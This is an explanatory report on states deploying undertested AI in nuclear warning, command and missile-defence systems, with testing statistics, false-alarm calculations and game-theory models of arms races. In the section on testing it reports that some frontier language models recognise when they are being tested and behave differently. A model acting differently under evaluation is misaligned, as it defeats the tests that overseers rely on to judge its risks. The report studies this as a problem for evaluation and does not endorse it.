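# Deploying untested AI in military and strategic defence systems when states distrust each other

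## What does it mean to deploy strategic AI before it has been tested?

Undertested AI is artificial intelligence that a state deploys before realistic trials have shown how often it fails and in what ways. It matters most in strategic systems, those on which nuclear deterrence or national survival depends: early warning of missile attack, nuclear command and control, missile defence, long-range strike, and the intelligence and cyber forces that support or threaten the others. Some analysts fear that states which distrust each other will rush AI into these systems and end up in a war that none of them wanted. Others think a state takes a greater risk by waiting.

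Suppose a nuclear-armed state, A, learns that its rival, B, is automating missile warning. A has a similar programme. In the laboratory, A's software distinguishes rocket launches from harmless heat sources faster than its officers can, but nobody has tested it through a year of odd weather, broken sensors and deliberate deception, and eighteen months of trials remain. If A waits and B's system works, B may understand a crisis some minutes before A does. If A switches its own system on now, it gains speed immediately, but with an unknown error rate. A could propose that both sides finish testing first, but it would have to believe B's answer. Distrust here means that a state thinks its rival is unlikely to show restraint in return.

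The case is invented, but it is close to reality. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command network and that its early-warning systems are already semi-automated. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found technical and media reports of AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms.

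### Where AI enters strategic systems

Early warning starts with infrared satellites, ground radars and aircraft. Computers search their signals for the heat of a rocket or a ballistic path. AI would combine these signals faster and, its backers hope, produce fewer false alarms. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor detect a threat, and that officers then check it again.

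In nuclear command and control, AI would give commanders a picture of the situation, propose courses of action and update target lists as new intelligence arrives. General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command in 2025, called AI "central" to modernising the command and control system and said that human judgement would remain the final authority.

Missile defence leaves less time for judgement. Software must tell a warhead from decoys and guide an interceptor towards it, and armed forces already let machines handle some close-in defence of ships and bases because people react too slowly. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the possibility that launch decisions could be based on a false positive. In long-range strike, AI can steer the weapon. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2025) cite Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed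 underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

Intelligence and cyber forces have no nuclear weapons, but they may affect nuclear stability as much as anything else on the list. Sethi (2026) describes how analysts imagine pattern-recognition software that could find mobile missile launchers or even track submarines in the deep ocean. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports on "left of launch" operations, in which the American military would use AI to predict a missile launch and disable the missile beforehand.

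In most of these uses, AI advises humans. Saltini and colleagues stress that today's decision-support software processes information, suggests options and carries out orders once a person has authorised them, but makes no launch decisions. The United States, France, the United Kingdom and China have all promised human control over the decision to launch, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, is a precedent for going further.

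AI that only advises can still do harm. A president who keeps the final say may see only what the software has selected, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is known as automation bias. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues on similar grounds that a "human in the loop" does not remove the pitfalls of AI in war. Whether a system advises or controls therefore determines who acts, but is a much weaker guide to what caused the action.

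### How untested is untested?

Hardly any military system enters service with no testing at all. More often engineers have tried it in the laboratory, on recorded or simulated data, and have yet to try it with real crews, worn equipment and an opponent who wants it to fail. Or they have tested it properly and then changed it, by retraining the model on new data or connecting it to another sensor, so that the old results describe a system that no longer exists. (Machine learning makes both gaps harder to close than they are for ordinary software.)

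Testing can also stop early. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The Osprey had been tested, but its managers lacked knowledge of one particular way it could fail.

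"Pre-emption" also needs care, because writers on this subject use it for two different acts. One is early deployment, the term used here for putting a system into service before testing is finished to avoid falling behind a rival. The other is pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because it believes the other side is about to attack. (A preventive war is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger over years.) State A in the example is considering only early deployment, and it may want the system so that it never feels driven to strike first.

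### The security dilemma and nuclear deterrence

The standard explanation for why B would mind A improving its own warning is the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis defined this as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. Even without ill will, each side arms for its own protection, sees the other arming, and may end up less secure than it began.

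Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if Russia built alone. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum concluded in favour of building, but Jervis notes that it left out the possibility that neither side would build. State A could make the same argument for warning software, with the same omission.

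Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He counted warning systems as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. AI makes that classification somewhat less clear. A network that recognises a missile in flight threatens nobody, but similar methods applied to similar sensors might help to find missiles on the ground, and B cannot inspect A's software to learn what it is used for.

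Finding missiles on the ground matters because nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Submarines are the usual example. When both sides have such a force, neither gains by shooting first. Counterforce, an attack on the opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities, threatens this arrangement. If each government fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack, each has a reason to use them early, and knowing that the other has the same fear strengthens that reason. Strategists call this crisis instability. Jervis writes that in 1914 both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and that this mistaken belief pushed them towards war.

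SIPRI expects the main second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, while smaller arsenals may become more vulnerable. If that is right, AI will unsettle some pairs of rivals much more than others.

### Three ways a conflict grows

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

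- In deliberate escalation, leaders cross a line knowingly because they expect to benefit. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British economy.
- Inadvertent escalation comes from an act that its author thought tolerable and the other side did not. In late 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after dismissing the possibility of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war.
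- In accidental escalation nobody intended the act itself. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

A faulty AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation. Misidentifying a target would be an accident. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces might escalate a conflict inadvertently if the victim concluded that its deterrent was under attack. A leader who launches missiles because of a false warning escalates deliberately. Discussions of "accidental" nuclear war can easily miss this last case, because the launch is intentional and the only accident may be the false warning.

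### The worry as a chain of four claims

The case for alarm runs through four steps:

1. Distrust leads states to deploy AI sooner than they otherwise would.
2. Deploying sooner makes the AI less reliable.
3. Unreliable AI changes the incentives to attack, or creates false signals of attack.
4. Those incentives or signals lead to war.

Each step depends on the one before, so the probability that all four happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. If each step had, for illustration, a 50% chance, all four would happen one time in sixteen. That is a reason to be sceptical of confident predictions of disaster, but it offers little reassurance when the disaster is a nuclear war.

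Distrust between states may not always speed deployment, because armed forces have their own reasons to want equipment that works, and because they are slow. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But slowness gives only limited protection against untested equipment. Scharre observes that the F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

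Skipping tests to deploy a system sooner need not make it less reliable, if the tests would have found nothing or if engineers repair faults quickly once crews begin using it. States test systems because nobody can know beforehand whether either condition will hold.

The third step of the argument has two branches, false signals and changed incentives. False signals require the AI to malfunction, and safeguards may catch them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged an alarm of five incoming American missiles to be false, partly because such a small attack seemed unlikely and partly because he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. Sunlight on clouds had set off the alarm. Knowing that a system is unproven can therefore be a safeguard, but only while its operators remember it. Changed incentives require no malfunction. An AI that located submarines perfectly would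 be more frightening than one that failed half the time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified. Undertesting adds to this danger mainly because neither side knows what the other's system can do.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This counts against scenarios in which machines start a war without human approval, but less against those in which a false warning leads policymakers to authorise one. The time available to decide also matters. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a leader may have only minutes if the plan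 is to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations.

### The case for moving faster

Many officials and scholars reject the premise that waiting is the cautious choice. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer of equipment, wrote in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb made a similar argument, warning that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got it first. On this view, a rival that can see and decide faster may coerce or defeat a state whose own system is still in trials, and the benefits of testing would not make up for that.

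A separate argument is that AI will make nuclear crises safer. The Tsinghua University scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, whose 2018 report Saalman summarises, argued that when nuclear-armed states lack mutual trust and struggle to guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable warning would reduce misjudgement. On both accounts, distrust is a reason to want AI. The older systems that AI would replace also make mistakes. During the Cold War, one warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet bombing attack. A fair assessment would compare the new system's errors with the old one's in the same conditions. This requires testing, although a state could do some of it by running the new system beside the old before relying on it.

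Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents from even a very advanced AI. This view is hard to reconcile with the warning against delay. If second-strike forces are safe whatever a rival builds, a state loses little nuclear security by spending another year on tests. The delay is dangerous only if AI might put those forces at risk, which is also what people worried about early deployment fear.

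## Why is AI for strategic systems hard to test?

State A, in the example above, had eighteen months of trials left on its missile-warning software. Whether it should wait depends partly on how much it could learn from them. It could learn a great deal from trials of an aircraft or a radar, but it would learn less from trials of AI in a strategic system, because nobody has data from a large nuclear attack and an enemy will look for the inputs that the testers left out.

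### How a military tests a system

Test and evaluation means the trials and analysis a military uses to establish that a system works, and within what limits, before relying on it. The United States publishes its rules for this in some detail.

Developmental testing comes first, while engineers are still building the system. Government test teams check the parts and then the whole system against the specification. For A's software, they would run recorded satellite data through it, count the launches it missed and the heat sources it mistook for launches, and send the results to the engineers.

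In operational testing, a separate test agency has ordinary crews use the system in conditions as close to war as it can arrange. A program that meets its specification may still fail here, perhaps because a tired crew cannot make sense of the display. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI and autonomous systems that explicitly covers missile defence, also sets rules for the data. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on a second and check it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, with some examples unlike anything in the training data, so that developers cannot train the model to pass the test.

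After testing, officials decide from the results whether to certify the system as safe and fit for use. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires additional reviews for weapons that choose their own targets. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. At the second review, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that engineers can reprogramme it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If engineers later change the software, they must test it again to check that the changes have not weakened the weapon's safety features.

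The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March. A system that receives the waiver must still be tested, but senior officials no longer have to check that the tests were adequate.

The directive's scope is a larger gap for strategic systems. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Missile-warning networks and software that drafts options for a president are not weapons, so they would presumably bypass the senior review, although ordinary testing rules would still apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises a similar doubt about "agentic" software that plans and carries out military tasks in several steps, because it is unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to it.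 The rules are also changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

### What machine learning breaks

Testers can read the rules a programmer wrote for conventional software, but a machine-learning model derives its own procedure from examples and stores it in numerical parameters, of which an image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions. The model's outputs are hard to predict, and a small change in the input can alter them, so testers cannot safely generalise from the cases they have tried. For example, a model that recognises a missile plume at noon and at midnight may still miss one at dusk. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional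 comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

The trouble is worst when conditions differ from the training data. Ten years of satellite images contain ten years' worth of weather, wildfires and gas flares, as the sensors of that period recorded them. Given something new, a model will usually still produce an answer, often with no sign that the answer is little better than a guess. (Older software has the same weakness, as the sunlit clouds behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983 showed.)

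Engineers have hardly any real data on nuclear attacks. Satellites record many launches of space rockets and test missiles, so engineers can measure fairly well whether a model detects a single launch. But nobody has recorded hundreds of missiles rising at once while jamming and explosions knock out the sensors. Developers have to simulate that, and the simulation includes their own assumptions about the enemy's plan. A model can then score perfectly by learning those assumptions. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote in its report for fiscal 2024 that testers must couple digital models with live data to keep them realistic. That is sound advice, but testers can't follow it for a mass nuclear attack because there are no live data from one.

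A rival can study the software for weaknesses and may exploit them with decoys, staged heat sources or false radio traffic. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and testers can play the enemy, but they can only try the tricks they have thought of. A failure rate measured on typical inputs is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system will fail when a rival chooses inputs to make it fail.

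Testers also cannot include the enemy's own systems in their tests. Suppose that state A's software recommends dispersing mobile missiles as a precaution. State B's software classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert, which A's software then counts as further evidence of danger. Both programs may have passed every test, because the fault lies in how they interact. Engineers with access to both programs could connect them and observe the result, but B has good reason to keep its software secret, so A would have to guess how it behaves.

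Retraining a model makes its old test results out of date, and can cause it to fail cases it used to get right even while its average performance improves. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the rapid pace of such changes as a further difficulty for testers. Freezing the software would keep the old results valid, but the model would gradually become outdated as the rival's missiles and tactics changed. The Pentagon's order to field new models within 30 days leaves little time to repeat a long test programme.

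Language models are hard to test partly because some behave differently when they can tell they are in a test. Developers' 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, describe signs that frontier models can recognise tests, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra recorded more such signs than before. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. These problems are a greater concern for a general who uses a language model to summarise intelligence than for one whose software only classifies heat signatures. Official test methods have also lagged behind these models. The 2024 Department of Defense manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial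 and error) until test procedures for them mature.

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose A's testers run *n* trials, each independent of the others and representative of real use, and see no failures. If the true failure rate per trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

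(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred trials without a failure show only that a system's failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need roughly 470,000 in total.

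If each trial is a day on watch, 300,000 trials take more than 800 years. Replaying old recordings is faster, but fifty years of recordings provide only about 18,000 days, enough to show a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 6,000. A computer can easily simulate 300,000 days, but they are useful evidence only if they resemble real ones, and near-copies of a few scenarios provide far less evidence than the same number of varied days. Strictly, testers must restart the count whenever engineers retrain the model, although they might reasonably carry over some confidence after a small change.

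Mathematical proof can replace some of the trials, and the guidebook recommends formal methods, which use it to establish properties of a system. Engineers might prove, for example, that a program never issues an alert based on one sensor alone, but they cannot prove that a bright spot on an image is a missile.

### What is an alarm worth?

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per day may look like an absurdly strict target. Suppose, though, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it meets the target exactly. Over 100 million days:

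- Attacks come on 100 days, and the system detects 99 of them.
- The other 99,999,900 days are quiet, and the system raises about 1,000 false alarms.

Of the 1,099 alarms, 99 are real, so an alarm is true about 9% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09

Attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones even when the system almost never errs. Even if the system detected every attack, only about 9% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise that share to about 50%.

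A second, independent sensor helps far more. If it performs as well as the first, both will raise a false alarm on the same quiet day only once in 10 billion days, or 0.01 times in the 100 million. Both will detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. When both raise an alarm, it is true about 99.99% of the time, but requiring them to agree means missing one more attack in every hundred. The American two-sensor rule described earlier is based on this reasoning.

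This calculation assumes that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. If just 1% of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, the pair will raise about 10 joint false alarms in the 100 million days, and a joint alarm will be true about 91% of the time. If 10% do, the figure falls to about 50%. AI could create such shared causes where none existed before. Engineers might train the satellite model and the radar model on the same simulated attacks, or use one model to merge both streams into a single assessment. A fault in the common software could then defeat both checks, even though the hardware is separate.

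The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same single sensor is true about 99% of the time. Two governments with identical software but different levels of distrust could therefore read the same alert very differently, and no test of the software would show which of them had started from the right figure.

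### Does military AI face weaker standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the United States is holding military AI to weaker standards than it applied to nuclear power and other dangerous technologies, and that talk of an arms race with China is the excuse. The nuclear engineers of the Cold War also worked during an arms race. One of them, Manhattan Project veteran Chauncey Starr, still held that experts should measure a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

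Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have filled the gap by borrowing terms from safety engineering and loosening their meaning. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI labs have applied the term to claims such as a model not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a failure rate or a setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object to general benchmarks for the same reason. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, but a good score on puzzles cannot show that a model is fit to find targets.

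Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels, an established way to grade a system by how often it may fail when called upon. The 3/*n* rule gives the number of failure-free trials each level would require if such trials were the only evidence.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure on demand | Clean trials needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
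| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The strict end of level 4 is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which brings back the figure of 300,000 trials.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that the labs' terms cannot provide the assurance that the older ones did. It is harder to judge whether warning and command systems have suffered, because their test records are secret and the labs' public frameworks were not written for them. Directive 3000.09 makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous weapons, but it sets no number. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves the military to decide what is acceptable.

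The newest official findings are more about oversight than failure rates. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, which counts 378 reported uses of AI across the Pentagon. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the GAO found that the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. It also found that a council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

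GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some for target recognition and surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is the purpose of an evaluation. It is more troubling that three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment, because monitoring is how a military discovers that its old test results no longer apply. The sample was small, though, and some projects were at an early stage.

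Testers may also lack independence. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. People who must deploy a system on schedule may be less inclined to find reasons to delay it, but they know better than outsiders how troops will use it.

### Simulation, staged release and the human baseline

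Advocates of faster deployment reply that testing also includes simulation and releasing a system to a few units first to learn from their reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the Pentagon considers modern test methods crucial to getting equipment to troops faster, and finds that the department's policies need updating to support those methods. CNAS (2025) wants testers to revise their measures as they learn, because a system with a good technical score may not perform well in the field. It also notes that safety rules written for crewed vehicles can slow tests of uncrewed ones.

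Staged release is already policy for defence against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directs officials to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of use. This suits drone defence, where attacks are frequent and a crew may learn within weeks whether its equipment works. A nuclear warning system may wait decades for its first real attack, and its operators may get no chance to apply the lesson. Engineers can study each false alarm in peacetime, so field experience can help them reduce false alarms, but how well the system would detect a real attack remains nearly unknown.

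The other reply is that the human process AI would replace has never passed such a test either. Nobody knows how often tired officers would miss a real attack, or how a president would judge an ambiguous warning with ten minutes to decide. It seems inconsistent to demand 300,000 error-free trials of the software and none of the staff. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that average human performance is the wrong standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Two processes with the same error rate could be unequally dangerous if one spreads its mistakes over time and the other makes them all on the same day.

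That is a strong objection to approving a model on the grounds that it matches the average officer. It is a weaker objection to running the new system beside the old, as suggested earlier, provided that testers examine each error as well as the totals. If State A ran both for a year without a false alarm, this would show only that the false alarm rate was probably below 3 in 365 days, or about one every four months. But A would also have a list of the days on which the software and the officers disagreed, which its engineers could start working on.

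## Why would distrust make a state deploy AI before testing is finished?

State A's engineers can work through that list of disagreements only if A's leaders give them time. How long the leaders will wait depends partly on how much they distrust B, and also on enmity, which here means how much A would lose if B won the race. A government can feel either one without much of the other. It might be fairly sure that its rival will finish testing but expect ruin if it is wrong, or it might not mind much if it expects an ally to deploy before testing is finished.

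### How much trust does waiting require?

Suppose A and B each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to finish testing or deploy early. The table gives illustrative payoffs for A, and B's are symmetric.

| | B finishes testing | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes testing | 3 | 0 |
| A deploys early | 2 | 1 |

Both states do best if both finish testing, because each gets a system it understands and neither falls behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If *p* is the chance, in A's view, that B will finish testing, then A can expect:

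- from testing, 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from deploying early, 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Testing is better for A only if 3*p* > 1 + *p*, where *p* is the probability A assigns to B also testing, so *p* must exceed 1/2. If A thinks B is 60% likely to test, A tests. At 40%, A deploys early, even though it would still prefer that both sides test and has learned nothing new about its software.

A state needs more trust in its rival when it has more to lose by waiting. If greater enmity makes testing while B deploys worse for A, the 0 in the table might become −3. Testing is then worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3, which exceeds the 1 + *p* from deploying early only if *p* is above 0.8. A government that puts the chance of B's restraint at 70% would test in the first game but deploy early in the second.

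A also has to consider what B thinks of A. Suppose A sees a 60% chance that B has the payoffs in the original table and a 40% chance that B would deploy early whatever A did. If a B with the original payoffs has doubts about A and holds back only 80% of the time, the overall chance that B holds back is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. At that chance A deploys, even though both governments may have wanted to wait.

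All this assumes that deploying alone is worth less than joint restraint. If it were worth 4 instead of 2, A would do better to deploy no matter what B did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust makes no difference. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this prisoner's dilemma view to people who want their country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work. It rejects the view, arguing that racing brings risks of its own, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

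Which game-theory model fits the rivalry probably depends on the AI system. A state that automates missile warning mainly wants to avoid being slower than its rival, and an unexplained false alarm would hurt it too, so an agreement by both sides to hold back looks attractive. An AI that could find the rival's submarines might be most valuable to a state if no other state had one.

### Why is restraint so hard to see?

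A cannot look up *p*. It can count missile silos and watch shipyards by satellite, but B's warning software runs on secret computers. B may be able to go from running the software alongside its officers to relying on it with little more than a changed setting and a new instruction to staff. The radars, crews and data traffic would look the same from outside. Even if B is telling the truth when it says that trials continue, it could switch on the unfinished version overnight in a crisis. Inspectors or shared test records might help, but they would also show A how the system works and perhaps how to fool it.

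Careful testing by state A does not solve the problem, because state B can see A's budget and speeches but not how carefully A tests. Davidovic and Regan point out in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that a state can test its weapons rigorously and still develop them in a way that makes other states insecure, so that they rush their own into service without adequate tests.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the probability one state assigns to another preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy states can overcome doubts about each other by sending costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A costly signal is an act with stakes high enough that a hostile state would refuse to fake it, but low enough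 that a nervous, honest state would still dare to do it.

In principle, such a signal exists however low trust is at the start. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. "Benign" players earned $1 if both sides cooperated, 67 cents if they alone defected, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if they alone cooperated. These are the payoffs in the table above divided by three. "Hostile" players earned most by defecting against a partner who cooperated. Players knew the odds that their partner was benign, but not their partner's actual type. The first round's stakes ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second, so signalling by cooperating in the first round could cost a player little or a lot.

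As Kydd's mechanism predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often after first rounds with middling stakes, and players trusted costlier signals more. But when only a third of players were benign, benign pairs still ended in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at the middling stakes that should have suited them best. The players were students playing for small sums, so their results can't show how often governments would fail. But they had an advantage over State A because they knew the true odds that their partner was benign and saw the partner's first move.

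Distrust may be correct. Kydd (2007) argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. If B is going to deploy early, a more trusting A would wait and get 0 instead of 1. With better information about B, A would still deploy early and would be more confident that it was right.

### What does enmity do to safety?

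States may cut safety even when neither has misread the other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are racing to put a powerful and dangerous military technology into use. The model has five main quantities:

- *x*, a state's capability, which reflects things like its wealth and military spending.
- *s*, its investment in safety, from 0 to 1. This is also the chance that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins and puts it into use.
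- *k* = *x* − *s*, its performance in the race. Each unit of safety costs one unit of performance.
- *m*, the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is high, a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory, and when it is low the result is mostly luck.
- *η*, enmity, from just above 0 to 1.

With A as state 1 and B as state 2, A's chance of winning is a logistic function of the two performances:

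*P*₁ = e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster, which hits both states, is worth 0. If B wins and avoids disaster, A gets 1 − *η*. A's expected payoff is therefore

*U*₁ = *s*₁*P*₁ + (1 − *η*)*s*₂(1 − *P*₁)

At the maximum enmity of 1, A is as badly off when B succeeds as it is in a disaster.

In one case, the two states are equally capable and both know it. The paper does not present the solution below, but the solution needs only the paper's assumptions. Both states start from the same safety level *s*, so each has an even chance of winning, and A considers adding a little safety.

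The gain is that A's victories become safer. A wins half the time, so each unit of added safety is worth 1/2. The cost is that A wins less often. At even odds, the logistic curve has a slope of *m*/4, so each unit of safety lowers A's chance of winning by *m*/4. Every victory that passes to B turns a payoff of *s* into (1 − *η*)*s*, a loss of *ηs*. A stops adjusting when gain and cost are equal:

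1/2 = (*m*/4) × *ηs*

Solving for *s*, and remembering that safety cannot exceed 1, gives

*s* = min(1, 2/(*mη*))

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk at enmity 0.2 | Risk at enmity 0.4 | Risk at enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

The middle row shows that risk can rise sharply as enmity increases. At *m* = 10, states with enmity of 0.2 take no risk, but at an enmity of 0.4 the probability of disaster is about 50%.

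Suppose *m* = 10 and enmity is 0.8. If both states are perfectly safe, each expects a payoff of 0.6. If A alone cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% and its expected payoff rises to about 0.71. B has the same incentive, so the two states keep undercutting each other until safety reaches 0.25, where a further cut would no longer raise either state's payoff. Each state still has a 50% chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen to 0.15.

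These percentages show that rational leaders could accept large risks, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *m* or *η* for missile warning. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials in a future AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Enmity in this sense depends on the technology as well as the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also expect even bitter enemies to cut few corners when developing a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. By the same reasoning, a state should hurry less over AI that schedules aircraft repairs than over AI that might reveal where its missile submarines are.

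Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. Emery-Xu and colleagues link this growing certainty to the later willingness to go ahead with the first nuclear test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere. The explanation is plausible, but the United States also entered the war in those years, which would have raised enmity and secrecy regardless of what the physicists knew.

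### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

So far each state has known exactly how capable the other is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with a race in which each knows only its own capability, and find that knowing the rival's capability can make the race either safer or more dangerous. If two states learn that they are far apart, the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. But if they learn that they are nearly level, they may abandon safety precautions.

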